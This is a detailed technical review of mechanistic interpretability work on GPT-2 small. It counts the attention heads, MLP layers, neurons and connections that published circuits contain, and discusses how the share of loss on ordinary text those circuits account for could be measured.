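Chen and colleagues then compared how often each head appeared among the contributors to a connection on the two sets of prompts. They used only controls on which the model did not predict a particular one of the three names. Heads from the published circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls in layers 2 to 6, and about 15 points less often in layers 7 and 8. The ten strongest heads from outside the circuit appeared at most 19 points less often. In layer 0, the frequency changed little for either group.

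An appendix gives figures for individual heads, calculated from all 100 prompt pairs and every route into the receiving heads. In each cell, the first figure is for the indirect-object prompts and the second is for the controls.

| Head | Receiving heads | In the published circuit? | Share of credit | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | S-inhibition | Yes | 4.4% / 0.2% | 97% / 56% |
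| 5.5 | S-inhibition | Yes | 3.0% / 0.3% | 95% / 57% |
| 4.11 | Induction | Yes | 2.9% / 0.5% | 97% / 81% |
| 8.6 | Name movers | Yes | 1.5% / 0.6% | 100% / 91% |
| 0.1 | S-inhibition | Yes | 10.8% / 14.7% | 100% / 100% |
| 1.8 | S-inhibition | No | 6.2% / 7.7% | 100% / 100% |

The results for heads 3.0 and 5.5 match their published roles, since a head that responds to repetition should have little effect when nothing repeats. Head 8.6 keeps about 40% of its share of credit on the controls, so it may influence the name movers even when there is no repeated name to avoid. This could be relevant to its unexplained presence in two sequence circuits.

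Head 0.1 behaves like 1.8, which is outside the circuit. Chen and colleagues suggest that heads in layer 0 act like a bias term, a contribution the model receives on every prompt. If so, a high contribution score for 0.1 is not evidence that a task needs that head specifically.

Head 0.1 may still belong in the indirect-object circuit, because a head's contribution can differ from its causal effect. It could contribute the same amount to every prompt and still write something different when a name repeats. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues found that its output affects the S-inhibition heads.

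The test therefore gives more reason to doubt circuits found by ranking contributions than circuits found with contrast prompts. A ranking without a control would put head 0.1 near the top for almost any task, so two circuits found that way would appear to share it.

Chen and colleagues could not run the same test on greater-than because they had no matched control. Even with the start year changed to 01, the prompt still calls for a later year. Components in the published circuit did rank higher than others, with a median rank of 10 compared with 22, or 8 compared with 14 when layer 0 was left out. Without a control, though, those ranks can't show whether heads 5.5, 6.9 and 9.1 contribute because of the comparison or would contribute on any similar sentence.

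### What a head with several jobs means for a circuit

If a head performs the same operation everywhere, each new circuit that contains it is easier to explain. A researcher who finds head 4.11 in another circuit can start by hypothesizing that it passes information from one token to the next, and then needs to work out only what information it passes and what the circuit uses it for.

If a head does several unrelated jobs, its description in one circuit applies to only one kind of prompt, and researchers have to work out separately what it does in any other circuit. Removing the head to change one behaviour may also damage others. Lan and colleagues give this as a reason to document shared circuits before editing a model.

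A whole head may also be too large a unit for describing functions, because a feature or direction within it can have a narrower role. In *Talking Heads*, for example, one or two directions carried most of an S-inhibition head's signal to name mover 9.9, leaving most of the S-inhibition head's 64 dimensions available for other functions. Similarly, neuron circuits proved more specific than component circuits in larger models.

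A head can therefore appear in a published circuit while most of what it does remains unexplained. The number of heads in published circuits is at best an upper limit on the number that researchers understand.

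## How many heads, MLP layers and neurons the published circuits contain

The published circuits of GPT-2 small contain 36 of its 144 heads on a strict count and 56 on a generous one. Nobody seems to have published such a total, so the totals below are new counts made from the published lists.

### Adding up the heads

The strict count includes circuits for indirect objects, greater-than, sequences and acronyms. Researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the model ablated, and it kept most of the model's performance. From the sequence circuits, the strict count takes only the five heads that Lan and colleagues call important. Removing any one of these heads from the circuits that contain it lowers performance by at least 20% on average.

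The generous count adds every other head that a study of a particular task names, even if the evidence for it is weak.

| Source of the heads | Heads listed | New heads | Running total | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 26 | all 26 | 26 | 18% |
| Greater-than, main circuit | 7 | 5.1, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 | 31 | 22% |
| Sequences, important heads | 5 | 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 | 34 | 24% |
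| Acronyms | 8 | 1.0, 11.4 | **36 (strict)** | 25% |
| Sequences, remaining heads | 18 | 0.5, 4.10, 5.0, 6.1, 6.6, 6.10, 7.2, 7.6, 8.1, 8.9, 9.5 | 47 | 33% |
| Greater-than, full circuit and number lists | 5 more | 0.3 | 48 | 33% |
| Gendered pronouns | 5 | 0.4, 4.3, 6.0, 10.9 | 52 | 36% |
| Verb agreement, named heads | 5 | 0.8, 11.6, 11.7 | 55 | 38% |
| Weekdays | 6 | 10.3 | **56 (generous)** | 39% |

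The order of the rows affects how many heads each task appears to add, but not the total. If the indirect-object circuit came last among the first four, it would add 18 heads instead of 26. Those 18 heads, half of the strict total, are in none of the other three lists. Ten of the 36 heads are in two of the four lists, and none is in more than two.

The generous count leaves out the heads from the gender-bias study, which appear in a diagram but aren't listed. It also leaves out Africa's larger circuits for verb agreement. Including the largest of these would raise the total to at least 125 heads without explaining much.

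### How much the cut-offs matter

The strict total depends on the cut-off for the sequence heads, which is a 20% average drop in performance over the three tasks when a head is removed. Lowering it to 10% would add heads 6.10 and 8.1, for a total of 38. A cut-off of 5% would give 43, and counting all the sequence heads would give 47. The cut-off is arbitrary. For example, removing head 6.10 lowers performance on number words by 24%, but the strict count excludes it because its average drop is 18%.

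The strict count is also inconsistent across tasks. A sequence head has to pass the 20% test, while some indirect-object heads affect performance by only about 1%. Leaving out the eight backup name movers would lower the strict total only from 36 to 29, because one of them, head 10.10, is also in the acronym circuit.

Published summaries of the circuits give different totals again. Haklay and colleagues tabulated the heads in the indirect-object, greater-than and acronym circuits. Their three lists together contain 27 different heads, but omit the backup name movers. They also asked the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to recall the indirect-object circuit. Its answer included many of the right heads but also 1.4, which isn't in the circuit, so a count should start from the original papers.

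### Shares by parameters and token positions

The 36 heads in the strict count are a quarter of the model's heads but contain only 5.7% of its parameters (7.1 million, at about 197,000 per head). The 56 heads in the generous count contain 11.0 million parameters, or 8.9%.

Leaving the embeddings out of the denominator raises these shares to 8.3% and 13.0%. Even all 144 heads together contain only 22.8% of the model's parameters, counting the embeddings.

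Counting pairs of a head and a token position gives much smaller shares than counting heads alone, such as the 1.1% that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit. The greater-than prompt has about 12 tokens, which makes 1,728 pairs across the model's 144 heads. The seven heads of the main circuit matter at the last token, so they account for about 0.4% of the pairs.

These two percentages can't be added because they refer to positions in different sentences. Some heads also act at several positions. In a sequence prompt, for example, head 4.4 links each number or month to earlier ones.

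### Why MLP layers break the count

The number of MLP layers in a circuit depends almost entirely on the criterion for including one. Hanna and colleagues identified four MLP layers in the main greater-than circuit and eight in the full circuit. Lan and colleagues list all 12 of the model's MLP layers in their version of the indirect-object circuit, because the original study left every MLP layer running.

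The sequence tasks are a more informative test because Lan and colleagues removed each MLP layer from the full model, one at a time. The table shows how much performance the model lost without each layer, with the average calculated from their three figures.

| MLP layer | Other circuits that include it | Numerals | Number words | Months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Greater-than (full), pronouns | 62.6% | 96.0% | 84.8% | 81.1% |
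| 1 | Greater-than (full) | 9.3% | 34.7% | 8.3% | 17.4% |
| 2 | Greater-than (full) | 2.7% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| 3 | Greater-than (full), pronouns | 2.7% | 18.2% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| 4 | none | 14.2% | 49.2% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| 5 | Pronouns | 12.6% | 25.2% | −6.4% | 10.5% |
| 6 | none | 15.8% | 33.5% | 10.2% | 19.8% |
| 7 | Greater-than (number lists), pronouns | 11.9% | 29.7% | 19.4% | 20.3% |
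| 8 | Greater-than (main) | 25.2% | 43.2% | 41.3% | 36.6% |
| 9 | Greater-than (main) | 71.3% | 84.1% | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| 10 | Greater-than (main), pronouns | 32.7% | 42.1% | 32.5% | 35.8% |
| 11 | Greater-than (main), pronouns | 21.2% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 21.9% |

If the 20% rule for important heads is applied to the averages, seven MLP layers pass (0, 4 and 7 to 11). These include the four in the main greater-than circuit, so the strict total is seven of 12 MLP layers. MLP 6 falls just below the threshold and MLP 7 just above it. The comparison with heads is also imperfect, because the rule for heads is based on losses measured within the circuits rather than in the full model.

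The generous count includes all 12 MLP layers. MLPs 4 and 6 are in neither the greater-than circuit nor the pronoun circuit, but removing them lowers performance on number words by 49% and 33%, respectively.

The fact that the published circuits include all 12 MLP layers is little evidence of how much researchers understand. On number words, removing any MLP layer except MLP 3 lowers performance by more than 20%, so this test hardly separates the layers that do something specific from those that the model needs in general. The same layer can also affect similar tasks differently. Removing MLP 5 lowers performance on number words by 25% but seems to improve performance on months by 6%. The 6% may be a misprint, since it is the only positive figure among the 36 that Lan and colleagues report.

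### Neurons

The 12 MLP layers contain 36,864 neurons, and researchers have explained very few of them as parts of a circuit. The most detailed neuron-level study of a task is Hanna and colleagues' analysis of MLP 10 in the greater-than circuit. They plotted ten neurons individually, or 0.03% of the model's total, and the largest group whose contributions they summed had 200 neurons, or 0.5%.

Ten is the better count of the neurons researchers have explained, because a plot of the neurons' summed effect doesn't show what each one contributes. Even for those ten, the plots show only their effect on two-digit years, not what they do on other text.

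Each neuron has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and one bias, so ten neurons have about 15,000 parameters, less than a tenth of one head. The share of the model's parameters that the circuits contain therefore depends mostly on how the count treats MLP layers:

| Parts counted | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| Heads and greater-than neurons (10 or 200) | 5.7% | 9.1% |
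| Heads and whole MLP layers (7 or 12) | 32% | 54% |

The 54% is a poor measure of coverage, because more than four fifths of it comes from MLP layers whose neurons are almost all unexplained. The 9% is closer to the share of the model for which researchers have proposed a function, but it understates how much of the model the circuits use, since the greater-than circuit fails without its MLP layers.

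No neuron is known to appear in the circuits for two tasks. Vig and colleagues also studied neurons in their work on gender bias, and Hanna and colleagues cite them for a similar finding, that most neurons have almost no effect on the task. Nobody seems to have checked whether the few that matter for gender bias include any of the greater-than neurons. The text of the greater-than study identifies its neurons by rank, not by their numbers in the layer, so a researcher would have to repeat the ranking to find out which neurons they are.

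Other studies don't choose neurons by their importance to one task. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, and Stolfo and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that regulate how confident a model's predictions are. Neither study provides a second task circuit to compare with greater-than. A neuron that changes the model's confidence could affect many tasks and still be missing from all their circuits, because its effect may hardly show up in a comparison between two answers.

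### Connections

Circuits also specify which components influence each other, and by this measure they cover even less of the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections, a number that follows from its structure. Layer *l* comes after 13*l* earlier components (12 heads and one MLP per layer) and the embeddings. Each head can read from all of them in three ways, through its queries, keys and values. An MLP layer can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer. Summing over the layers from 0 to 11 gives:

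- into heads: Σ 12 × 3 × (13*l* + 1) = 31,320
- into MLP layers: Σ (13*l* + 13) = 1,014
- into the output: 156 components + 1 for the embeddings = 157

About 96% of the connections therefore lead into heads, and 28,512 of these come from other heads. The 36 heads in the strict count have 1,734 possible connections among themselves, or 6% of the 28,512. For the 56 heads in the generous count, the share is 15%. The share of connections has to be much lower than the share of heads, because a quarter of the heads can form only about a sixteenth of the pairs.

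Those percentages are upper limits on the head-to-head connections inside the union, and actual circuits use far fewer. The ACDC run on greater-than kept 68 connections, 0.2% of the model's total. Nainani and colleagues' version of the original indirect-object circuit has 110, but they distinguish token positions, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Even if the counts could be added and the circuits shared no connections, the total would be only about 0.5% of the model's connections.

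The best-studied circuits contain well under a tenth of the model's connections, though the evidence supports this only as a rough estimate. A complete total would need the connections for all the circuits in one format.

### How the choice of tasks shapes the total

Researchers chose tasks that GPT-2 small does well and that are easy to measure, so the heads in these circuits are not a random sample of the model's heads. Haklay and colleagues note that the literature documents only a few well-established behaviours. They found that Claude Opus 4.1 could often infer plausible functions for a circuit's parts even when it didn't acknowledge knowing the published findings, and suggested that having few possibilities makes guessing easier.

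The prompts are narrower than the names of the tasks suggest. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates for indirect objects. Thirteen are about giving something to someone, and the other two end in "said to". Hanna and colleagues found the greater-than circuit with a single template.

Lan and colleagues used three templates for their sequences and required the model to give the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one. They dropped any set of names or items that failed this test for even one sequence. They avoided random words between the members of a sequence, because the model sometimes failed on such prompts, and spaced the members regularly to make its predictions more confident. These choices make a circuit easier to find, but they also exclude prompts on which the model might rely on other heads.

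Most of the tasks are also alike in that the prompt already contains the answer or something closely related to it, such as the name, the capital letter or the last number. The model has to find that token and move it, or something derived from it, to the end of the text. Such tasks favour heads that detect repetition and later-layer heads that copy tokens. Layers 7 to 11 contain 42% of the model's heads but 64% of those in the strict count (23 of 36).

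Acronyms fit this pattern, and six of the eight acronym heads were already among the 34 from the other three kinds of task. The pronoun and verb tasks fit it less well, since the model has to choose a word form that suits the subject. Four of the five heads listed for each are outside the strict count, which is about what randomly chosen heads would give, because 75% of all heads are outside it. The lists are short, so this is only weak evidence that circuits for less similar tasks would add many new heads.

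If so, studying similar tasks makes the circuits look more alike than they would across a broader range of behaviours, and it makes the total count of heads in circuits too low.

Using contrast prompts probably lowers the total too. Without them, Zhang and colleagues found eight general heads that the hand-found circuits lack. Adding these would raise the generous total from 56 to 64. Seven of the eight are in layers 1 and 2, and the total of 56 includes only three of the 24 heads in those two layers.

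## How much of the loss on ordinary text the circuits account for

The published circuits contain 36 to 56 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but that count doesn't show how much the heads contribute when the model predicts ordinary text. Loss is the natural measure, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 to minimise it. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. *Copy Suppression* measured an average loss of 3.047 on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 OpenWebText documents, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 21.

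### The formula and its baseline

To measure the circuits' coverage, a researcher would keep every component in their union, ablate all the others, run the model on ordinary text and compute

loss recovered = (baseline loss − union loss) / (baseline loss − full loss)

The full loss is the intact model's loss, and the baseline loss is the model's loss when the union is ablated too. In a hypothetical example, the baseline loss is 8.05, the union loss is 5.05 and the full loss is 3.05. The union then recovers 3.00 of the 5.00 gap between the baseline and full losses, or 60%.

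A limited search found no published measurement of this for GPT-2 small. The real figure would depend heavily on the baseline. The next table keeps the invented union loss of 5.05 and assumes that the union includes all 12 MLP layers, as the generous count does.

| Baseline (illustrative) | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros replace all heads and MLP layers | 11.05 | 75% |
| Averages replace all heads and MLP layers | 8.05 | 60% |
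| Averages replace the heads, and the MLP layers stay active | 6.05 | 33% |

Only the last baseline isolates what the heads add. The other two also credit the union with everything the MLP layers do.

Loss recovered can also exceed 100%, because removing something from a model sometimes lowers its loss. When *Copy Suppression* deleted the token embeddings from the residual stream just after MLP 0, the loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044. By that point MLP 0 has already written its own version of each token into the stream.

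### Why task scores can't replace it

The indirect-object circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance on its task, and the greater-than circuit keeps 89%. Both percentages measure something much narrower than the share of loss recovered on ordinary text. The indirect-object score compares only two names, so the probabilities of all other tokens don't affect it.

A circuit can match the full model's logit difference and still have a much higher loss. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, while the isolated circuit gives them 0.7% and 0.02%. Both favour "Mary" by 35 to 1, so their logit differences are equal and the circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score. But the loss on "Mary" is 0.71 for the model and 4.96 for the circuit.

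The ablations used in circuit studies are unlikely to cause such a collapse on the task's own prompts, because the replacement outputs come from similar prompts and still carry the information that a name, a capital letter or a year should come next.

Ordinary text has no common template. An average over OpenWebText contains almost no information about whether the next token should be a name, a year or a comma, so the remaining components would have to determine that. The task scores don't measure whether the union can do this.

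A good loss doesn't show that a particular circuit is present, either. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) examined DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2. DistilGPT-2 lacks the layers that contain most of the greater-than heads on the paper's list, but its perplexity (e raised to the average loss) is still reasonable on simple stories and Wikipedia text. The paper concludes that perplexity is not enough to tell whether a circuit is intact. However, its list includes head 1.5, which is not in the circuit Hanna and colleagues published, so the result is weak evidence about that circuit.

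### A rare behaviour has little effect on the average

Even a perfectly explained circuit recovers little loss if its behaviour rarely matters in ordinary text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a behaviour matters for one token in 10,000 and that its circuit lowers the loss on that token by 3. The average loss falls by 0.0003, which is 0.006% of the gap of 5.00 in the first example. A hundred such behaviours, each affecting different tokens, would account for 0.6% of the gap.

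A weak but common effect lowers the average loss far more. For example, a mechanism that lowers the loss by 0.1 on one token in five reduces the average by 0.02, about 67 times as much as the rare behaviour does.

Most of the published tasks are probably rare in ordinary text in the form researchers studied. The union of the circuits could still recover more loss than those tasks explain, because its heads are also active on other text. Previous-token heads, for example, attend to the previous token even in random text. But the circuits don't explain any loss that the heads recover by doing something else.

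### Keeping a head is not explaining it

The formula counts everything each head does, including any functions that no circuit study has described. In the extreme case, keeping the entire model recovers 100% of the loss without explaining how the model works.

Some of the components the union would keep are unexplained even on the circuits' own tasks. Wang and colleagues write that they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers and layer norms contribute. The MLP layers are even less well understood, because almost all of their neurons are unexplained.

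Loss recovered is therefore at best an upper limit on how much of the loss researchers can explain. A stricter measure would keep only the part of each head that matches its published description and ablate the rest. *Copy Suppression* did this for one head, 10.7.

### How much of head 10.7 one mechanism explains

Head 10.7 suppresses the copying of earlier tokens. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

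To find out how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains, *Copy Suppression* restricted the head in two ways on OpenWebText:

- **Where it reads from:** the head kept only what it copied from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next. Averages replaced the rest.
- **What it writes:** for each of those tokens, the head kept only the part of its output that lowers that same token's logit.

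The paper then measured the KL divergence between the restricted model's predictions and the original ones, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. It compared the result with the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with an average:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

This has the same form as loss recovered, with the removed head as the baseline. The answer was 76.9%, but it depended on the measure:

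| What the restricted head had to preserve | Share of the direct effect explained |
|---|---|
| The model's predicted probabilities (KL divergence) | 76.9% |
| The average loss | 82% |
| The loss on each token, counting increases and decreases alike | 45% |

The last two rows differ because errors can cancel. Head 10.7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. If the restriction raises the loss by 0.1 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the average loss stays the same even though both predictions have changed. The same could happen with a union of circuits, so a loss-recovered figure would be more convincing alongside a measure in which errors can't cancel.

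It is also unclear how demanding the test is. When the paper applied it to every head in layers 9 to 11, head 10.7 scored highest. But each restriction alone also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, which are not thought to suppress copies. A high score therefore isn't enough to show that the description is right.

A harder test recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model predicted each earlier token, and left the head's output alone. This preserved 25% of the effect. The figure rose to 61% when the researchers allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary. They concluded that the head has other important functions.

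The evidence is strongest for the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In a sample of these, 80% met the paper's criteria for copy suppression. Copy suppression is therefore probably the head's main function on ordinary text, though any estimate from 25% to 82% is defensible for how much of the head's effect it explains.

### What removing heads costs

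How well researchers understand a head doesn't determine how much loss it accounts for. For head 10.7, the paper gives two conflicting figures. Its plot of the loss with different parts of the head's effect removed runs from 3.03 to 3.044, so the increase can be at most 0.014. But according to a footnote, removing a head's direct effect raises the loss by more than 0.05 for ten of the 12 heads in layer 10, including 10.7. Either increase is small compared with the full loss of about 3.05.

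According to the same footnote, removing the direct effect of any head in layers 0 to 8, except head 8.10, raises the loss by less than 0.05. Twenty of the 36 heads in the strict union are in this group. These heads can still be important, because early heads work mainly by changing the inputs of later components, which the direct effect doesn't include.

Adding up the increases in loss from removing single heads wouldn't give the increase from removing them all, because other heads can compensate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, using repeated blocks of random tokens. In GPT-2 small they were 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10, and all but 7.2 are in the greater-than circuit. It then replaced these heads' outputs with averages and measured how much of the benefit from repetition each model lost. The share lost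 ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7% in the most affected model.

Removing many heads at once can do damage that has little to do with which heads they are. The paper also removed larger groups of closely connected heads and compared them with random groups. In GPT-Neo-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, removing random groups from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of the benefit from repetition. Removing random groups matched only for size destroyed 63.5%.

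A loss-recovered test of the strict union would remove 108 heads and keep 36. A researcher would need to compare the result with the loss recovered by random sets of 36 heads from the same layers. If the random sets recovered nearly as much, the published circuits would have no special importance for ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues measured how much components differ in their effect on perplexity, using the Pythia models rather than GPT-2 small. They subtracted one component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers, and recorded the rise in perplexity on 200 sentences from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In the largest model, the effects of 156 removals spanned four to five orders of magnitude. If GPT-2 small is similar, a quarter of its heads could account for almost any share of the loss, depending on which heads are chosen.

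### Predictions from the current token alone

Much of a language model's improvement over guessing requires no circuit like the published ones. For example, "States" often follows "United", and a model can learn this from bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of each of several models that makes such predictions.

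A mask was trained on the model's frozen weights to keep each weight or set it to zero. The training rewarded masks that made the model's predictions match the bigram probabilities and penalised masks that kept many weights. The embeddings and layer norms were always kept.

The analysed subnetwork of GPT-2 small has 904,866 parameters, 1.1% of the 84.9 million that the mask could remove. On web text, its token-by-token losses have a correlation of 0.952 with those of a bigram model. The full model's losses have a correlation of only 0.624 with the bigram model's, because the full model also uses earlier words.

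Chang and Bergen then removed the subnetwork from the full model and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of web text. The loss rose sharply, while removing a random set of weights of the same size, spread over the same parts of the model, had almost no effect. Without the subnetwork, the larger models whose output they print could only repeat a single frequent token.

They also trained masks to preserve the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. The smallest of the resulting subnetworks were closer to the bigram model than to the full model. In GPT-2 small, such a subnetwork shared about seven times as many weights with the bigram subnetwork as expected by chance. Bigram predictions therefore seem to be an efficient way to reduce the loss when a network can keep only a few weights.

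In the models that Chang and Bergen examined, the first MLP layer holds the largest share of the bigram subnetwork. The strict union contains that layer, so it would recover some loss through simple word pairs, even though these have nothing to do with indirect objects or years.

Chang and Bergen suggest starting from the bigram subnetwork, adding known circuits and measuring how much the gap to the full model shrinks. This would count only the improvement the circuits make over the bigram subnetwork. In the earlier illustration, if the bigram subnetwork alone had a loss of 5.55, a union loss of 5.05 would close 0.50 of the remaining 2.50 gap, or 20% instead of 60%. Chang and Bergen released their subnetworks so that others could try this.

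### Replacing layers with sparse features

Other studies test a whole layer at once by replacing its output with a reconstruction made from sparse features and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Kissane and colleagues' figure of 76% is the loss recovered in this kind of test on the attention output of layer 8 in GPT-2 small. It covers only one layer, with the rest of the model intact, and errors can build up when researchers replace several layers together.

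*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, replaced all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that uses each MLP layer's input to predict the outputs of that layer and all later MLP layers. The transcoder has 589,824 features, of which 79 are active on average. Its reported token accuracy is 59%, which presumably means that the altered model's most likely next token matches GPT-2's that often. This accuracy can't be converted into a loss, and it doesn't cover the attention heads, which were not replaced.

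Goodfire then used features learned from general web text to study the greater-than task. It found features that promote later years, one of which is also active before large numbers in prices, percentages and measurements. Some of these features promoted nearly the same years whatever the start year was, whereas the combined effect of the neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied depended on the start year. So even for a well-studied behaviour, the parts that researchers find depend on how they divide the model.

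*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* tried something closer to keeping only a circuit. It traced the sparse features that mattered most after the prompt "Copyright (C" and found a group that seemed to represent being inside parentheses. In a different prompt that called for a closing parenthesis, deleting this group lowered the probability of ")" from 42.2% to about zero, while deleting a control group of the same size lowered it by 3 percentage points.

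But when the author kept only the traced features and deleted all the others, the predictions became meaningless. Deleting the traced features had small, seemingly random effects on hundreds of snippets of OpenWebText, although most of the snippets were presumably unrelated to the features' topics. Both experiments replaced features with zeros, which is a harsh form of ablation. They still suggest that parts can be necessary for a behaviour but far from sufficient to run the model, so the published circuits combined might recover very little of the loss on their own.

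### Two methods that start from ordinary text

Two methods published in May 2026 work on any text without a researcher choosing a task first. One assigns credit for a single prediction to the model's components and input tokens, while the other splits a model's weights into simpler parts.

Chen and colleagues tested the first on 300 sentences from the Pile in GPT-2 small. Their method scores each input token by how much it contributed to the prediction. To check the scores, they zeroed the tokens' embeddings one after another, once starting with the most important tokens and once with the least important. If the scores are right, the predicted word should lose probability faster when the most important tokens are zeroed first. The average area between the two probability curves was 0.085, compared with −0.001 for random scores and 0.084 for an existing method, and the difference had the right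 sign in every sentence.

This result is for GPT-2 small, but it does not measure how much of the loss the circuits account for. The test tracks the probability of the word that GPT-2 predicted, whether or not that word came next in the text. Chen and colleagues also kept only sentences for which the model predicted a content word with a probability of at least 10%. Without this filter, two thirds of the predictions would have been line breaks and punctuation, which count towards the loss like any other token.

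Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured loss on ordinary text, but in a different model. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile and split its 24 weight matrices, excluding the embeddings, into 38,912 simple parts. Only about 10,000 of these were in use. A second network estimates how important each part is at each position in a text. Training adjusts the parts to keep the model's output the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is fully or partly removed.

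On average, the model needs 205 parts at each position, about 2% of those in use. The table shows the loss under several conditions. "Training recovered" is the share of the original training run that the intact model needed to reach the same loss. The last column is a new calculation using the loss-recovered formula, with uniform guessing among all tokens as the baseline.

| Parts that stay active | Loss | Training recovered | Loss recovered |
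|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Important parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The last two columns describe the same losses but give very different impressions. A model learns the easiest patterns first, so most of its improvement over random guessing comes early in training. A union of circuits could therefore score above 90% on loss recovered and still predict text no better than GPT-2 small did early in training.

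Braun and colleagues compare their method with a result for GPT-4, in which replacing a single layer with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features gave the loss of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Their method does about as well while replacing nearly all of a much smaller model.

The method is less reliable when the removals are chosen to do as much damage as possible. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, which means the predictions had broken down. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to withstand every such attack, but removing several parts with low importance scores together can still do serious damage.

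Their measurement also differs from the union by selecting a new set of parts at each position, whereas the union keeps the same heads active for every token. A fixed set has to include every part that any text requires, so 2% per position is weak evidence of how small a useful union could be.

In the four-layer model, most of the parts in the attention layers have weights in several heads. Braun and colleagues call this only weak evidence that heads share computations, but they also support the claim with closer studies of particular behaviours. If GPT-2 small also spreads its computations across heads, a union of whole heads would include only fragments of some mechanisms, and its loss would be higher than we would expect from the number of heads.
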